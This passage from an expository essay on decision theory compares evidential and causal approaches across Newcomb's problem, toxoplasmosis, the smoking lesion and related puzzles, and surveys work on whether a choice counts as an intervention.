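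EDT extends to sequences of choices in two ways. Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential value conditions on the next act alone:

V(hₜ, aₜ) = Σ P(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ) × [u(eₜ) + V(hₜ₊₁, π(hₜ₊₁))]

Writing out the recursion gives the same formula for V(π) that holds under stability. An action-evidential agent uses this formula even when a hidden state influences its acts and stability fails, because it takes the probabilities to describe agents like itself.

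Policy-evidential value conditions on the agent's future acts as well:

V(hₜ, aₜ) = Σ P(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ, πₜ₊₁) × [u(eₜ) + V(hₜ₊₁, π(hₜ₊₁))]

Here πₜ₊₁ is the event that the agent's every later act, until the end of its life, is the one π prescribes for the history that actually occurs. Everitt and colleagues compare the evidence in action-evidential value to "what I do next" and the evidence in policy-evidential value to "the kind of agent I am". The argument for the policy version is that if an agent knows what it would do later, it should use that information now.

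### The kitten and the doctor

The two values differ in the sequential toxoplasmosis problem. Half of all agents have the parasite. An agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who removes any parasite for a fee of 4 units. An infected agent that skips the doctor falls ill at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise meets a kitten before falling ill. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten. The other numbers are the same as in the original problem, including the loss of 10 units from illness.

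Both kinds of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone. For an agent that has met a kitten, the probability of infection is 1/21 if it abstains and 4/9 if it pets, so the expected utility is about −0.48 for abstaining and −3.4 for petting.

Action-evidential and policy-evidential agents disagree about whether to see the doctor. An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.4 and to meet a kitten with probability 0.6. Skipping is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48), or about −4.3, so the agent prefers to pay the fee of 4. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. This lowers the probability of falling ill at once to 10/31, or about 0.32, and raises the value of skipping to about −3.5. That is better than paying the fee, so the agent stays at home.

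An agent that follows sequential causal decision theory would pet the kitten, which makes skipping the doctor worth −4.4, so it sees the doctor too.

The policy-evidential result depends on the probabilities given to an action that has no effect. An agent that falls ill immediately still has a second action, "yes" or "no", which changes nothing. Everitt and colleagues give each option a probability of 0.5. If agents in this position instead chose "yes" only 10% of the time, skipping the doctor would be worth about −4.9 to an agent that plans to choose "no" if it falls ill, and about −1.3 to one that plans to choose "yes", by a calculation that is not in their paper. Planning a pointless and unusual act could therefore lead a policy-evidential agent to skip the doctor.

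Everitt and colleagues consider a similar worry, that an agent might make rain seem less likely by planning to do improbable things if it rains. They answer that most such plans are not time-consistent, because once it rained, the improbable act would usually not be the best one. This answer does not cover acts that lose the agent nothing, such as calling out the result of a coin toss. A policy-evidential agent that nearly always calls the true result could make itself confident of heads by planning to call heads whatever happens. Action-evidential value and causal conditioning both avoid this error.

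### A contract and a look inside the box

Everitt and colleagues also describe two versions of Newcomb's problem with an added first step. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes it pay a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. It signs before the prediction, and the predictor responds by filling the opaque box. In the other, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. The table gives the values in dollars, again with a 1% error rate.

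| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse to sign, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse to sign, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
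| Do not look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Do not look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Both evidential agents refuse the contract and take one box. The causal agent pays $300,000 to sign and then also takes one box, because taking the second box would cost it $2,000 and that box contains only $1,000. If the prediction had already been made, signing could no longer affect what is in the opaque box, so the causal agent would refuse.

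Looking in the opaque box creates a difficulty for EDT. Once an agent has seen the content, its choice is no longer evidence about it, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. The plan to look and still take one box has a high policy-evidential value, but the agent would not carry it out. Both evidential agents therefore prefer not to look. To avoid this free information, the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 (990,000 − 501,000), and the policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. The causal agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking.

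An evidentialist can defend the refusal by pointing out that, in this model, agents that look and would take both boxes whatever they saw nearly always find the opaque box empty, and average $11,000. The policy-evidential figure reflects this. The action-evidential figure of 501,000 is too high for an agent that already knows it will take both, because it leaves the probability of a full box at 0.5. Here the policy version makes better use of what the agent knows, but in the doctor case the same feature lets the agent reassure itself with plans that have no effect.

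### Agents that predict their own actions

Everitt and colleagues give their agents a fixed model of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds learning. Its agents consider hypotheses called universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its observations. An agent starts with a weight w(λ) for each universe λ and updates the weights twice in every step:

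After acting: w(λ | hₜ, aₜ) ∝ w(λ | hₜ) × λ(aₜ | hₜ)

After observing: w(λ | hₜ, aₜ, eₜ) ∝ w(λ | hₜ, aₜ) × λ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The Bayesian control rule omits the update after acting. Averaging the universes by their weights gives a single distribution, ρ, which predicts both what the agent will do and what it will observe. To choose a policy, the agent keeps ρ's predictions of observations and replaces its predictions of actions with π:

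ρ^π(a₁, e₁, …, aₜ, eₜ) = ∏ₖ π(aₖ | hₖ) × ∏ₖ ρ(eₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected utility under ρ^π after every history, with later utilities counting for less. It is the optimal policy for action-evidential value when ρ is the agent's model. Like the models of Everitt and colleagues, ρ must give every action a positive probability.

The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the true universe is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight, a condition called a grain of truth. The agent's predictions of its own actions and observations then converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The prior weight of the true universe also limits the total expected error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If that weight is 1/1,000, the expected error over all time is at most about 10 bits.

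This assumption is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent. The agent's policy depends on its list of hypotheses, so adding that policy to the list can produce a new best response that the list still lacks. If there are several such agents, each agent's list must also include the others. The paper constructs a list that contains the agents that use it, using an idealised predictor that programs on the list can query. This proves that the assumption can hold, but not that a practical learning system would satisfy it.

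The paper gives two reasons for conditioning on actions instead of intervening on them. First, conditioning lets agents cooperate in ways that CDT does not, as in the dilemma between copies. This is an argument from good results, and a causalist will answer that each copy would have done better still by defecting. Second, present-day foundation models, which are large models trained to predict sequences, estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. Engineers may therefore build evidential agents. That is a reason to study such agents, but it does not show that they choose well.

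The paper also describes how two copies can come to cooperate when neither knows that the other is a copy. They play the dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to its opponent being a copy, and 1 − α to the opponent having a policy drawn independently from the same prior. Let m be the prior probability that a policy would have defected in every round so far. If both players have always defected, the copy hypothesis has weight α × m, since a single draw explains both players' moves, and the independent hypothesis has weight (1 − α) × m², since it requires two draws.

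With the payoffs above, cooperating is better once the probability of facing a copy exceeds 0.5, which happens when m falls below α / (1 − α). For α = 0.2, the copies defect until m falls below 0.25 and cooperate from then on. If policies that never stop defecting have a combined prior probability of 0.25 or more, the copies defect forever.

In this example, an agent that instead treated its past moves as interventions would never find out that it was playing a copy, because its opponent's defections have probability m under both hypotheses when the agent's own moves are left out of the calculation. An agent that followed sequential causal decision theory would discover the copy by conditioning on its past moves, but it would still defect.

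### Whether such an agent deludes itself

These agents update on their own actions, which is why the imitator in the prize-or-frog problem became certain of a prize it couldn't have known about. That imitator had only the expert's model, so it had no true hypothesis about itself. Suppose an agent instead gives probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that it picks based on knowing where the prize is, and 0.5 to the truth, that it picks at random. It plays repeatedly, with the prize placed afresh each time, and can always exchange its unopened box for 0.7.

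After its first pick, the agent puts the chance of a prize at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so it refuses the exchange, although the box is really worth 0.5. The first frog rules out the hypothesis that the agent knows where the prize is, and from then on it accepts. A frog takes two rounds on average to appear, and each refusal loses 0.2, so the expected loss from the delusion is 0.4. If the agent's prior contains a grain of truth, it can delude itself at first, but observations eventually correct what it infers from its own actions.

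The theorem gives no such protection for acts the agent never performs. Suppose an agent never pets kittens. The true universe gives petting a probability of zero, so conditioning on petting rules out the true universe, and the agent's forecast of what would follow comes entirely from false hypotheses. If those hypotheses associate petting with infection, the agent will avoid petting kittens, and nothing it observes will contradict its reason.

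Intervening on one's actions does not fully solve this problem. The paper proves that, outside a restricted class of games, any set of deterministic policies can be in equilibrium given suitable beliefs about untried acts, whether the agents update only on observations or also on their actions. Still, an agent that updates only on observations does not discard a true hypothesis about its environment merely because it is considering an unusual act. The paper recommends more active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, for both types of agent.

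### Choosing the policy before the prediction

Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much utility agents end up with. By this standard, an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and pet the kitten in the original toxoplasmosis problem. Since CDT gets only the toxoplasmosis problem right and EDT gets only Newcomb's problem right, they conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Several proposals are meant to get both problems right by keeping the do-operator but applying it to something that influences the prediction.

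The simplest proposal is to intervene on the policy before the predictor makes her forecast. If the forecast depends on the policy, the graph needs an arrow from the policy to the content of the opaque box. The value of the policy is then calculated with P(s | do(π)) in place of P(s). Each of the two policies has the same value as it does under conditioning, so the agent takes one box. No arrow runs from the policy to the parasite, so the agent still pets the kitten.

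This reply assumes that the agent chooses its policy early enough to influence the forecast. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. Any choice the agent makes after birth is too late to influence that forecast, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes. The reply also assumes that the agent will stick to its policy. Once the agent faces the boxes, an intervention on its act favours taking both, which is why the causal agent was willing to pay for a contract.

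### Choosing the output of a decision function

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, avoids the question of timing. It treats an agent's decision as the output of a function that an accurate predictor has in effect also computed. The intervention sets this output, which determines both the agent's act and the forecast. An agent that sets the output to "one box" can therefore expect the million even though the predictor acted years ago. Two exact copies share a function, so setting the output to "cooperate" makes both cooperate. Whether the agent has the parasite does not depend on the output, so the agent pets the kitten.

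The theory must assume that there is a fact about which parts of the world depend on the same function. This is plausible for two copies of a program, but less so for two people who reason in similar ways or a predictor who relies on a few telling habits. The theory must also explain what it means to suppose that a function has a different output from its actual one. The output of a fixed program on a given input is a mathematical fact, so the supposition may describe something impossible. An ordinary causal graph does not specify what else would change if the output were different.

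Everitt and colleagues noted that timeless and updateless decision theory, two forerunners of functional decision theory, had no explicit formalisation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves functional decision theory aside partly because the theory is hard to formalise for sequences of choices.

### Choosing inside a simulation

Another reply leaves CDT as it is and changes what the agent believes about its own location. If the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the agent, the agent facing the boxes cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Cooper and colleagues calculate that an agent that considers both possibilities equally likely gains 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 by taking one box. Any probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation is enough to favour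 one box.

In functional decision theory, a single choice determines both the act and the forecast. A simulated agent determines only the forecast, and a real agent determines only the act. The reply therefore works only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from reality, or has some other reason to think it might be part of the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to behave as it does. The simulated agent must also care about money that only the real agent will receive.

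For less accurate predictors, the result can depend on how the agent assigns probabilities to where it is. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent to predict its choice. If it lands heads, she fills the opaque box at random, so overall she is right 75% of the time. The agent chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, once in the simulation and once in reality. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, since a coin toss decides whether a person wakes once or twice without remembering any earlier waking.

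"Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2, which gives a 1/4 chance of being in the simulation. "Thirders" count the expected number of choices and put that chance at 1/3. With the usual amounts, causal agents of either kind take one box. If the transparent box contains $400,000, however, the policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 before the game, and the policy of taking both is worth $650,000. During the game, a causal agent who is a thirder expects to gain about $67,000 by taking only one box and does so, while a halfer expects to lose $50,000 that way and takes both. The reply therefore also depends on the agent assigning probabilities as a thirder does.

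Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends when the other party does not literally simulate the agent. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice without remembering the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with the same probability if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. This makes six simulations in total, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea.

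An exact model of this kind exists only when the dependence is a certain kind of polynomial. Cooper and colleagues can approximate any continuous dependence with a series of simulations, and for smooth ones they define suitable probabilities without simulations. If the dependence jumps, as when a predictor fills the box only for agents that are certain to take one box, the approach can fail. They show that in some such problems no reasonable assignment of probabilities makes CDT compatible with the policy that is best in advance. Even where the method works, it guarantees only that CDT permits the best policy, and CDT may also permit worse ones.

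## Whether a choice is an intervention at all

Proposals for making a causal theory recommend taking one box differ on where to intervene, but they all assume that choosing is an intervention on something. An evidentialist can deny this. If the usual causes of an act still operate while the agent decides, then the factor P(a | s) describes the decision too, and the agent has no reason to delete it.

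In their 1994 paper *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek traced much of the dispute between CDT and EDT to this point. In their view, both camps can accept the norm that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. They think the camps disagree about what it is to make a choice, and therefore about what to condition on. An evidentialist conditions on the act itself, and a causalist conditions on an intervention that brings the act about. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, quotes them as saying that the two sides differ about "whether an action is an intervention".

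### The smoking lesion with an extra variable

In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a common genetic cause might explain the real link between smoking and lung cancer. He was wrong, but the story became a standard test for decision theories.

Suppose 20% of people have the lesion. They smoke with probability 0.8 and get cancer with probability 0.6. For everyone else, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Smoking adds 1 unit of utility and cancer subtracts 20.

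Glymour and Meek add a variable to the graph that has an arrow into smoking and no incoming arrows, much like the extra parent in Pearl's 1994 paper. The variable is either idle or set to "smoke" or "abstain". When it is set, it determines what the person does, regardless of whether they have the lesion.

The new variable and the lesion both cause smoking, but neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Causal modellers assume the causal Markov condition, which implies that two such variables are independent unless someone has conditioned on one of their common effects. Learning that the new variable is set to "smoke" is therefore no evidence of the lesion.

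| What the person conditions on | Cancer if they smoke | Cancer if they abstain | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act, with the new variable idle | 0.35 | 0.13 | −6 | −2.6 |
| The intervention | 0.20 | 0.20 | −3 | −4 |

Both rows use the same formula for expected utility, but the person abstains if they condition on the act and smokes if they condition on the intervention.

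Some evidentialists reach the causal answer without the extra variable. They say the lesion must work through something the person can notice, such as a craving. Once the person has noticed the craving, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT also recommends smoking. Stern reports that this defence works in a number of important cases, but that philosophers now widely accept that it fails in others. It does not help the doctor who does not notice her own hunches.

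### Acts and actions

In *Causality*, Pearl defends the causal answer by distinguishing acts from actions. An act is behaviour as an observer sees it. It results from the agent's beliefs, dispositions and circumstances, so an observer can predict it from these causes and treat it as evidence of them. An action is an option the agent is still deliberating about. Pearl holds that an action can be neither predicted nor used as evidence, because the agent has not yet decided whether to take it. It becomes an act once the agent performs it. On this view, evidentialists mistakenly treat actions as acts.

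The distinction fits the policy of intervening only on the present choice, since a remembered action is already an act. But it is a distinction between two points of view on the same event, and the event's causes may operate whichever view is taken. For example, a doctor who thinks of treatment as an open option is still nine times as likely to choose it for a severe patient as for a mild one.

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock extended Glymour and Meek's proposal. According to Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Hitchcock wants decision theorists to use causal models to make explicit what they assume about a problem's causal structure and which question they are asking about it. "What should I expect if I learn that I smoke?" and "What should I expect if I make myself smoke?" are both good questions, and we can use the same graph to answer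 both. This advice is useful even to someone who doubts that the second question is the right one for a decision-maker.

### Choices fixed by prior causes

The extra variable has to stand for something in the world, and Schwarz, in the 2017 blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that there may be no such thing. Suppose that prior causes fully determine an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor sometimes errs only because she has imperfect access to those causes. Then no event could set the choice independently of them. Schwarz thinks such an agent still has a real choice. Almost nobody believes robots are free from prior causes, yet robots have to make decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to build them.

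Even if there is an independent influence, the agent may not control it. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations that act on a person's muscles and sometimes produce the act. In the smoking case, such fluctuations would be independent of the lesion, so they would count as interventions in the technical sense. But by conditioning on one, the person would learn what to expect after a twitch, which they cannot decide to have.

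Stern describes a reply to the first objection. Its defenders say that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other causes in the model, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, a person facing Newcomb's problem may be almost certain that their choice is not genuine, because the predictor is so reliable. They should still ask what would be best if it were, because the norms apply only in that case.

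But this reply leaves many agents without any norms. If an engineer knows that a hidden state influences everything a robot does, the robot never makes a genuine choice, yet the engineer still has to decide which rule to program into it.

A defender could instead stop treating an intervention as an actual event. Pearl's do(a) alters a model, which is possible even if prior causes determine every variable. But the agent is then asking what would be likely under a hypothetical action, which, as Stern points out, is not conditioning in the ordinary sense. Causalists and evidentialists would then be using different rules after all. So Glymour and Meek's single norm needs interventions that really occur, and Schwarz's objections are about whether they do.

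### Being unsure whether one is intervening

An agent might also be only partly confident that its choice is an intervention. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that this can be reasonable and that Glymour and Meek's advice does not cover it.

An obvious response is to average the two rows of the table. If a person believes with probability q that they are intervening, smoking is worth −3q − 6(1 − q) and abstaining is worth about −4q − 2.6(1 − q). Smoking is better if q is above about 0.77.

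But q may depend on what the person does. Suppose they start with q = 0.5 and think that someone who intervenes is equally likely to smoke or abstain. Only 32% of people smoke when the new variable is idle, so smoking would raise q to 0.61 and abstaining would lower it to 0.42. An evidentialist would use these revised figures and a causalist would not, which brings back the original disagreement. Stern argues that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework fails, and proposes a generalisation of his own earlier rule.

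### Unknown probabilities

That earlier rule addressed a different problem, which arises even if the agent is sure that it is intervening. The causal Markov condition is plausible for objective probabilities, but an agent may not know them. Schwarz gives an example, applied here to smoking, in which a person considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the probability that the person intervenes to smoke and the probability that they get cancer are both 0.9. Under the second, both are 0.1. The intervention and cancer are independent under either hypothesis.

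Before the person acts, their probability of cancer is 0.5. If they condition on intervening to smoke, the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of cancer becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The person now has a reason to abstain, although neither hypothesis connects the intervention with cancer. The unknown hypothesis works like a confounder. It is associated with both the intervention and the outcome, so the intervention is evidence about the outcome.

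Stern's earlier rule, interventionist decision theory, avoids this by evaluating each option separately under each causal hypothesis K. It then averages the results using the agent's current probabilities for the hypotheses:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × Σₑ P(e | do(a), K) × u(e)

In the example, the probability of cancer is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both options, so it no longer affects the choice.

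Schwarz argues that this rule makes the do-operator redundant. If K includes whether the person has the lesion, weighting by P(K) gives a cancer probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 for both options, even if the person conditions on the ordinary act within each hypothesis. This is the same calculation as the CDT formula, Σₛ P(s) × P(e | s, a). It is also close to the theories that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s, before the do-operator was introduced.

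If Schwarz is right, a causalist does not have to show that choices are interventions, and the theory applies even to a robot whose circuits determine everything it does. But the causalist then has to defend the weights P(s) without relying on facts about interventions.

### Evidence about the outcome of one's choice

An intervention can also lose its independence when the agent has information about what its choice will lead to. Philosophers call such choices exotic, and Hitchcock proposed a way to handle some of them. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells someone that their lungs will blacken. Hitchcock first alters the model to include the intervention, then conditions on the oracle's prediction. Given that their lungs will blacken, smoking makes no further difference to the person's risk of cancer, so they may as well smoke if they enjoy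 it.

Stern shows that this procedure does not always give the causal answer. In a case he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door. A resident looks into an infallible crystal ball and sees that their front door will be down tomorrow morning. The resident could kick the door down themselves, which would hurt a little but would not deter the burglar.

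Suppose the kick lowers utility by 1, a burglary lowers it by 1,000, and nothing else could bring the door down. If the resident intervenes by leaving the door alone, the burglar must have broken it, so the expected utility is −1,000. If they kick it down, the chance of a burglary is only 1 in 1,000, and the expected utility is −2. They therefore kick down their own door, although this does not affect which house the burglar picks.

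Treating the kick as an intervention removes any arrows into the kick. But either the kick or the burglar could bring the door down, and the resident has conditioned on the door being down. Conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent, since ruling out one makes the other more likely.

Evidence about the past does not cause this trouble. Stern describes a man, Muggsy, who knows he is short. On his planet, one gene causes shortness and a tendency to smoke, and another causes shortness and cancer. If Muggsy abstains, he probably lacks the smoking gene, which makes it more likely that the cancer gene explains his height. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke, even if he dislikes it. Intervening on smoking does not affect his height, so the intervention stays independent of both genes and he can abstain.

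For exotic choices, Stern proposes that the agent treat the evidence as an intervention too. The resident supposes that something unrelated to the kick and the burglar will bring the door down. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 either way, so leaving the door alone is worth −1 and kicking it is worth −2.

This gives the causal answer, but the resident has to deliberate using a probability they do not believe. Someone who sees the broken door in the crystal ball and does not plan to kick it should be nearly certain of a burglary. Stern accepts this and says only that the resident should set the belief aside while deciding. He takes no stand on whether refusing to kick is the right choice.

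The method also applies without oracles. Suppose a medical test shows that a patient's lungs are already black. The patient uses a statistical model in which smoking and a certain gene both blacken the lungs, and the gene also protects against cancer. The model's only variable for the state of the lungs is downstream of smoking. If the patient conditions on black lungs, a decision to smoke looks like evidence that they lack the protective gene. But their lungs were black before they made the decision, so it isn't evidence about the gene. Treating the black lungs as an intervention removes the error. Stern notes that in cases like this one, the intervention is also the correct way to update one's beliefs.

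### Constraints on the chances of choices

Stern's defence of this method draws on Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that "to us now what we do affects only the probability of the future". Stern takes Ramsey to mean that a person deliberating should treat their choice as irrelevant to anything already settled. For someone with a crystal ball, that includes part of the future.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern looks for an assumption that would justify this and also solve the problem of unknown probabilities. One candidate is Chance Transparency, under which a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that it will choose each option. In Schwarz's example, the two hypotheses would have to assign the same chance to the person intervening to smoke. Smoking would then not be evidence for either hypothesis, and the probability of cancer would stay at 0.5. Stern proves that independence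 is always preserved under uncertainty of this kind if every hypothesis gives the option the same probability.

Transparency does not help with exotic choices. An agent can be certain of one set of chances, condition on the crystal ball, and become equally certain of another set in which its choice depends on the burglar. Stern therefore considers a stronger assumption, Chance Indifference, under which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance, such as 0.5 each for two options. Evidence about the outcome would usually shift these chances, so an agent cannot make a genuine choice while treating such evidence in the ordinary way.

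Under Chance Indifference, every genuine choice is in effect a coin toss, so conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same result. But people's upbringing, genes and character make some choices more likely than others. Stern concedes that the assumption may be naive and probably false, and adds that this could be the start of a new argument against CDT.

### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

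Chance Indifference gives the agent a definite probability for each of its options. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent has, or should have, act credences, which are the probabilities it assigns to its own acts. Isaac Levi's slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn held that a decision model should contain no probabilities for acts.

One argument starts from the fact that the odds at which someone will bet on an event usually show how likely they think it is. Suppose a person who is still deciding whether to smoke can pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if they smoke. Buying the ticket gives them a reason to smoke, and they can make sure they win by smoking, so the price they would pay does not reveal a prediction. Levi also argued that an agent sure of choosing rationally would have to rule out its inferior options in advance, leaving it nothing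 to deliberate about.

If act credences do not exist, EDT seems to be in trouble, because

P(s | a) = P(s) × P(a | s) / P(a)

and the formula has no value without P(a). Glymour and Meek's version of CDT has the same problem, because it conditions on an intervention that the agent might or might not make. Pearl's formula for do(a) does not contain P(a) or P(a | s). It does contain P(e | s, a), but a modeller can take this from knowledge of how the world responds to the act.

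An evidentialist can do something similar. Someone who knows that half of all smokers have the lesion can use that figure for P(s | a) without estimating how likely they are to smoke. So the lack of act credences would not refute EDT, though the evidentialist would have to explain why the figure for other smokers applies to someone who is still deciding.

James Joyce, a defender of CDT, thinks that agents can have act credences, but by unusual rules. Stern reports him as holding that people who see themselves as free may form beliefs about what they will do that their earlier evidence doesn't support. Someone who has failed to quit smoking ten times may believe that they will abstain today because they have just decided to. Unlike a belief about the weather, this belief can become true because of the decision. Joyce's reply makes P(a) available again, but it also weakens the connection between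 P(a) and the agent's past behaviour. Evidentialists rely on that connection when they apply statistics about other people to a new choice.

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) defends act credences more fully. He regards the difficulty with bets as a flaw in using them to measure belief, not as evidence that there is no belief to measure. It would also be odd if a friend could say how likely a person is to smoke but the person, who knows more about their own habits, could not. If Hájek is right, conditioning on one's options is well defined, and Levi and Spohn's objection fails. A causalist can accept this and still refuse to use P(s | a) when choosing.

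### Deriving interventions from preferences or data

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, try to justify the use of interventions in decision theory by starting from an agent's preferences. Their agent ranks actions such as "set the interest rate to 5%" and conditional actions of the form "if this is true, do A, otherwise do B". They prove that if the ranking satisfies five axioms, the agent behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility, using a causal model, a probability distribution over the factors outside the model, and a utility function.

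In this framework, an agent's causal beliefs appear as indifference between interventions. Suppose a central banker is indifferent between setting the interest rate to 5% and setting the rate to 5% and unemployment to 6%. She may expect a 5% rate to produce 6% unemployment anyway, or she may not care what happens to unemployment. Because of this second possibility, several causal models can fit the same preferences. Halpern and Piermont prove that the model is unique exactly when, for each intervention and each further variable, there is only one value at which the agent is indifferent to setting that variable too.

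One axiom requires that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else. Another rules out circular causation, and a third rules out uncertainty about the causal equations themselves, though the agent may still be uncertain about factors outside the model. The theorem lets an economist test whether someone's preferences fit a causal model and find out what that person believes about causes. But it treats every option as an intervention from the start, so it cannot show that choices are interventions. It also covers only single decisions, though Halpern and Piermont expect an agent with such a model to be consistent over a sequence of simple interventions, because setting one variable and then another has the same result as setting both together.

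Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask instead when a decision maker with data may treat an action as an intervention. They begin with models that assign a distribution of outcomes to each action and make no further causal assumptions. They show that it is enough to add a symmetry assumption, which extends the assumption of independent and identically distributed data to the way outcomes respond to actions. They think this symmetry assumption is often implausible. It fails for the hospital manager in the first example because the doctor chose mostly severe cases for treatment.

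Their alternative begins with an assumption they call precedent, that "what I can do has been done before, and its consequences observed". This is usually easier to accept. Together with the assumption that causal mechanisms are independent of one another, and a conditional independence found in the data, it can justify treating actions as interventions. An agent can therefore be justified in using do(a) for one decision but not for another.

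### Judging a decision theory by imposing it

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes comparing decision theories by the average utility that would result if a policymaker got a whole population to follow each one, perhaps through education. In the notation used for policies, this is the expected utility under do(d), where d is the decision theory.

Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act that would be best for that agent. Under CDT, as he defines it, each agent should instead choose the act that would be best on average if everyone performed it. Suppose 60% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they did not, and the other 40% the reverse. Under CDT everyone would smoke, and the average utility would be 0.6. Under personal decision theory only the first group would smoke, and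 the average would be 1.

He proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory by this standard, and that CDT does at least as well as any theory that requires everyone to perform the same act, including EDT. The proofs assume that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities they maximise under their theory, and that the theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds to the agent's decision theory, and EDT can then do better.

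For personal decision theory, the first assumption is very strong, because the agent has to know exactly what utility each act would bring it. In the smoking lesion problem, that means knowing whether it would get cancer. An agent with this knowledge does not need averages, and conditioning and intervening agree for it. The comparison between CDT and EDT is more informative because the agents in it know only facts about the population.

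The result also depends on who intervenes. In Sjölander's model of the smoking lesion, an agent's decision theory and beliefs completely determine what a follower of CDT or EDT does, so if everyone followed one of these theories, the lesion would no longer influence smoking. Followers of EDT who abstain because of the old statistics would then be relying on a correlation that the policymaker has removed. This gives the policymaker a good reason to evaluate theories with the do-operator, but it does not show that individuals should regard their own choices as interventions if they have not been through such a programme and the lesion may still influence what they choose.

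### Writing an intervention as a condition

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that the contrast between the two operations is less deep than it looks. He considers models in which a context c, which gives the values of all the variables that the model does not explain, determines everything else. In such a model

P(e | do(a)) = Σ_c P(c) × P(e | a, c)

so one can find the effect of an intervention by conditioning on the act within each context and then averaging over contexts. Huber's explanation is that someone who learns of an intervention learns more than that a is true. They learn that somebody made it true and that the context stayed the same. Conditioning on all of this information gives the interventional probability, and CDT becomes a form of EDT that uses the agent's total evidence.

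Huber's formula has an advantage over the rule that Schwarz derived from Stern's, because it yields an expected utility that does not depend on how one divides the possibilities into hypotheses. When one weights by P(K), that division can change the recommendation. If K left out the lesion, for example, the person would be back to abstaining.

But an evidentialist objects that the formula leaves the weights P(c) as they were before the act. If the context includes the lesion, ordinary conditioning on smoking would replace P(c) with P(c | a). The formula also has a technical problem when the context determines everything. Such a context determines what the agent would ordinarily do, so conditioning on a different act in it means conditioning on an event with probability zero. Huber notes that such conditional probabilities may be undefined and that one can consult the causal model instead,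 but this requires already knowing what an intervention does in the model.

Huber says a decision maker's evidence often includes the information that she brings about the act entirely by herself. A doctor who knows that her patients' appearance sways her lacks that information, so given all her evidence, her decision to treat a patient is still a sign of severe disease.

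## What past actions reveal when memory is complete and when it is not

People who disagree about whether a choice is an intervention can still agree on what to infer from it afterwards. Conditioning on past actions and intervening on them give beliefs about the hidden state that differ by a single quantity, and we can use that quantity to determine when the difference matters.

### When the two updates agree

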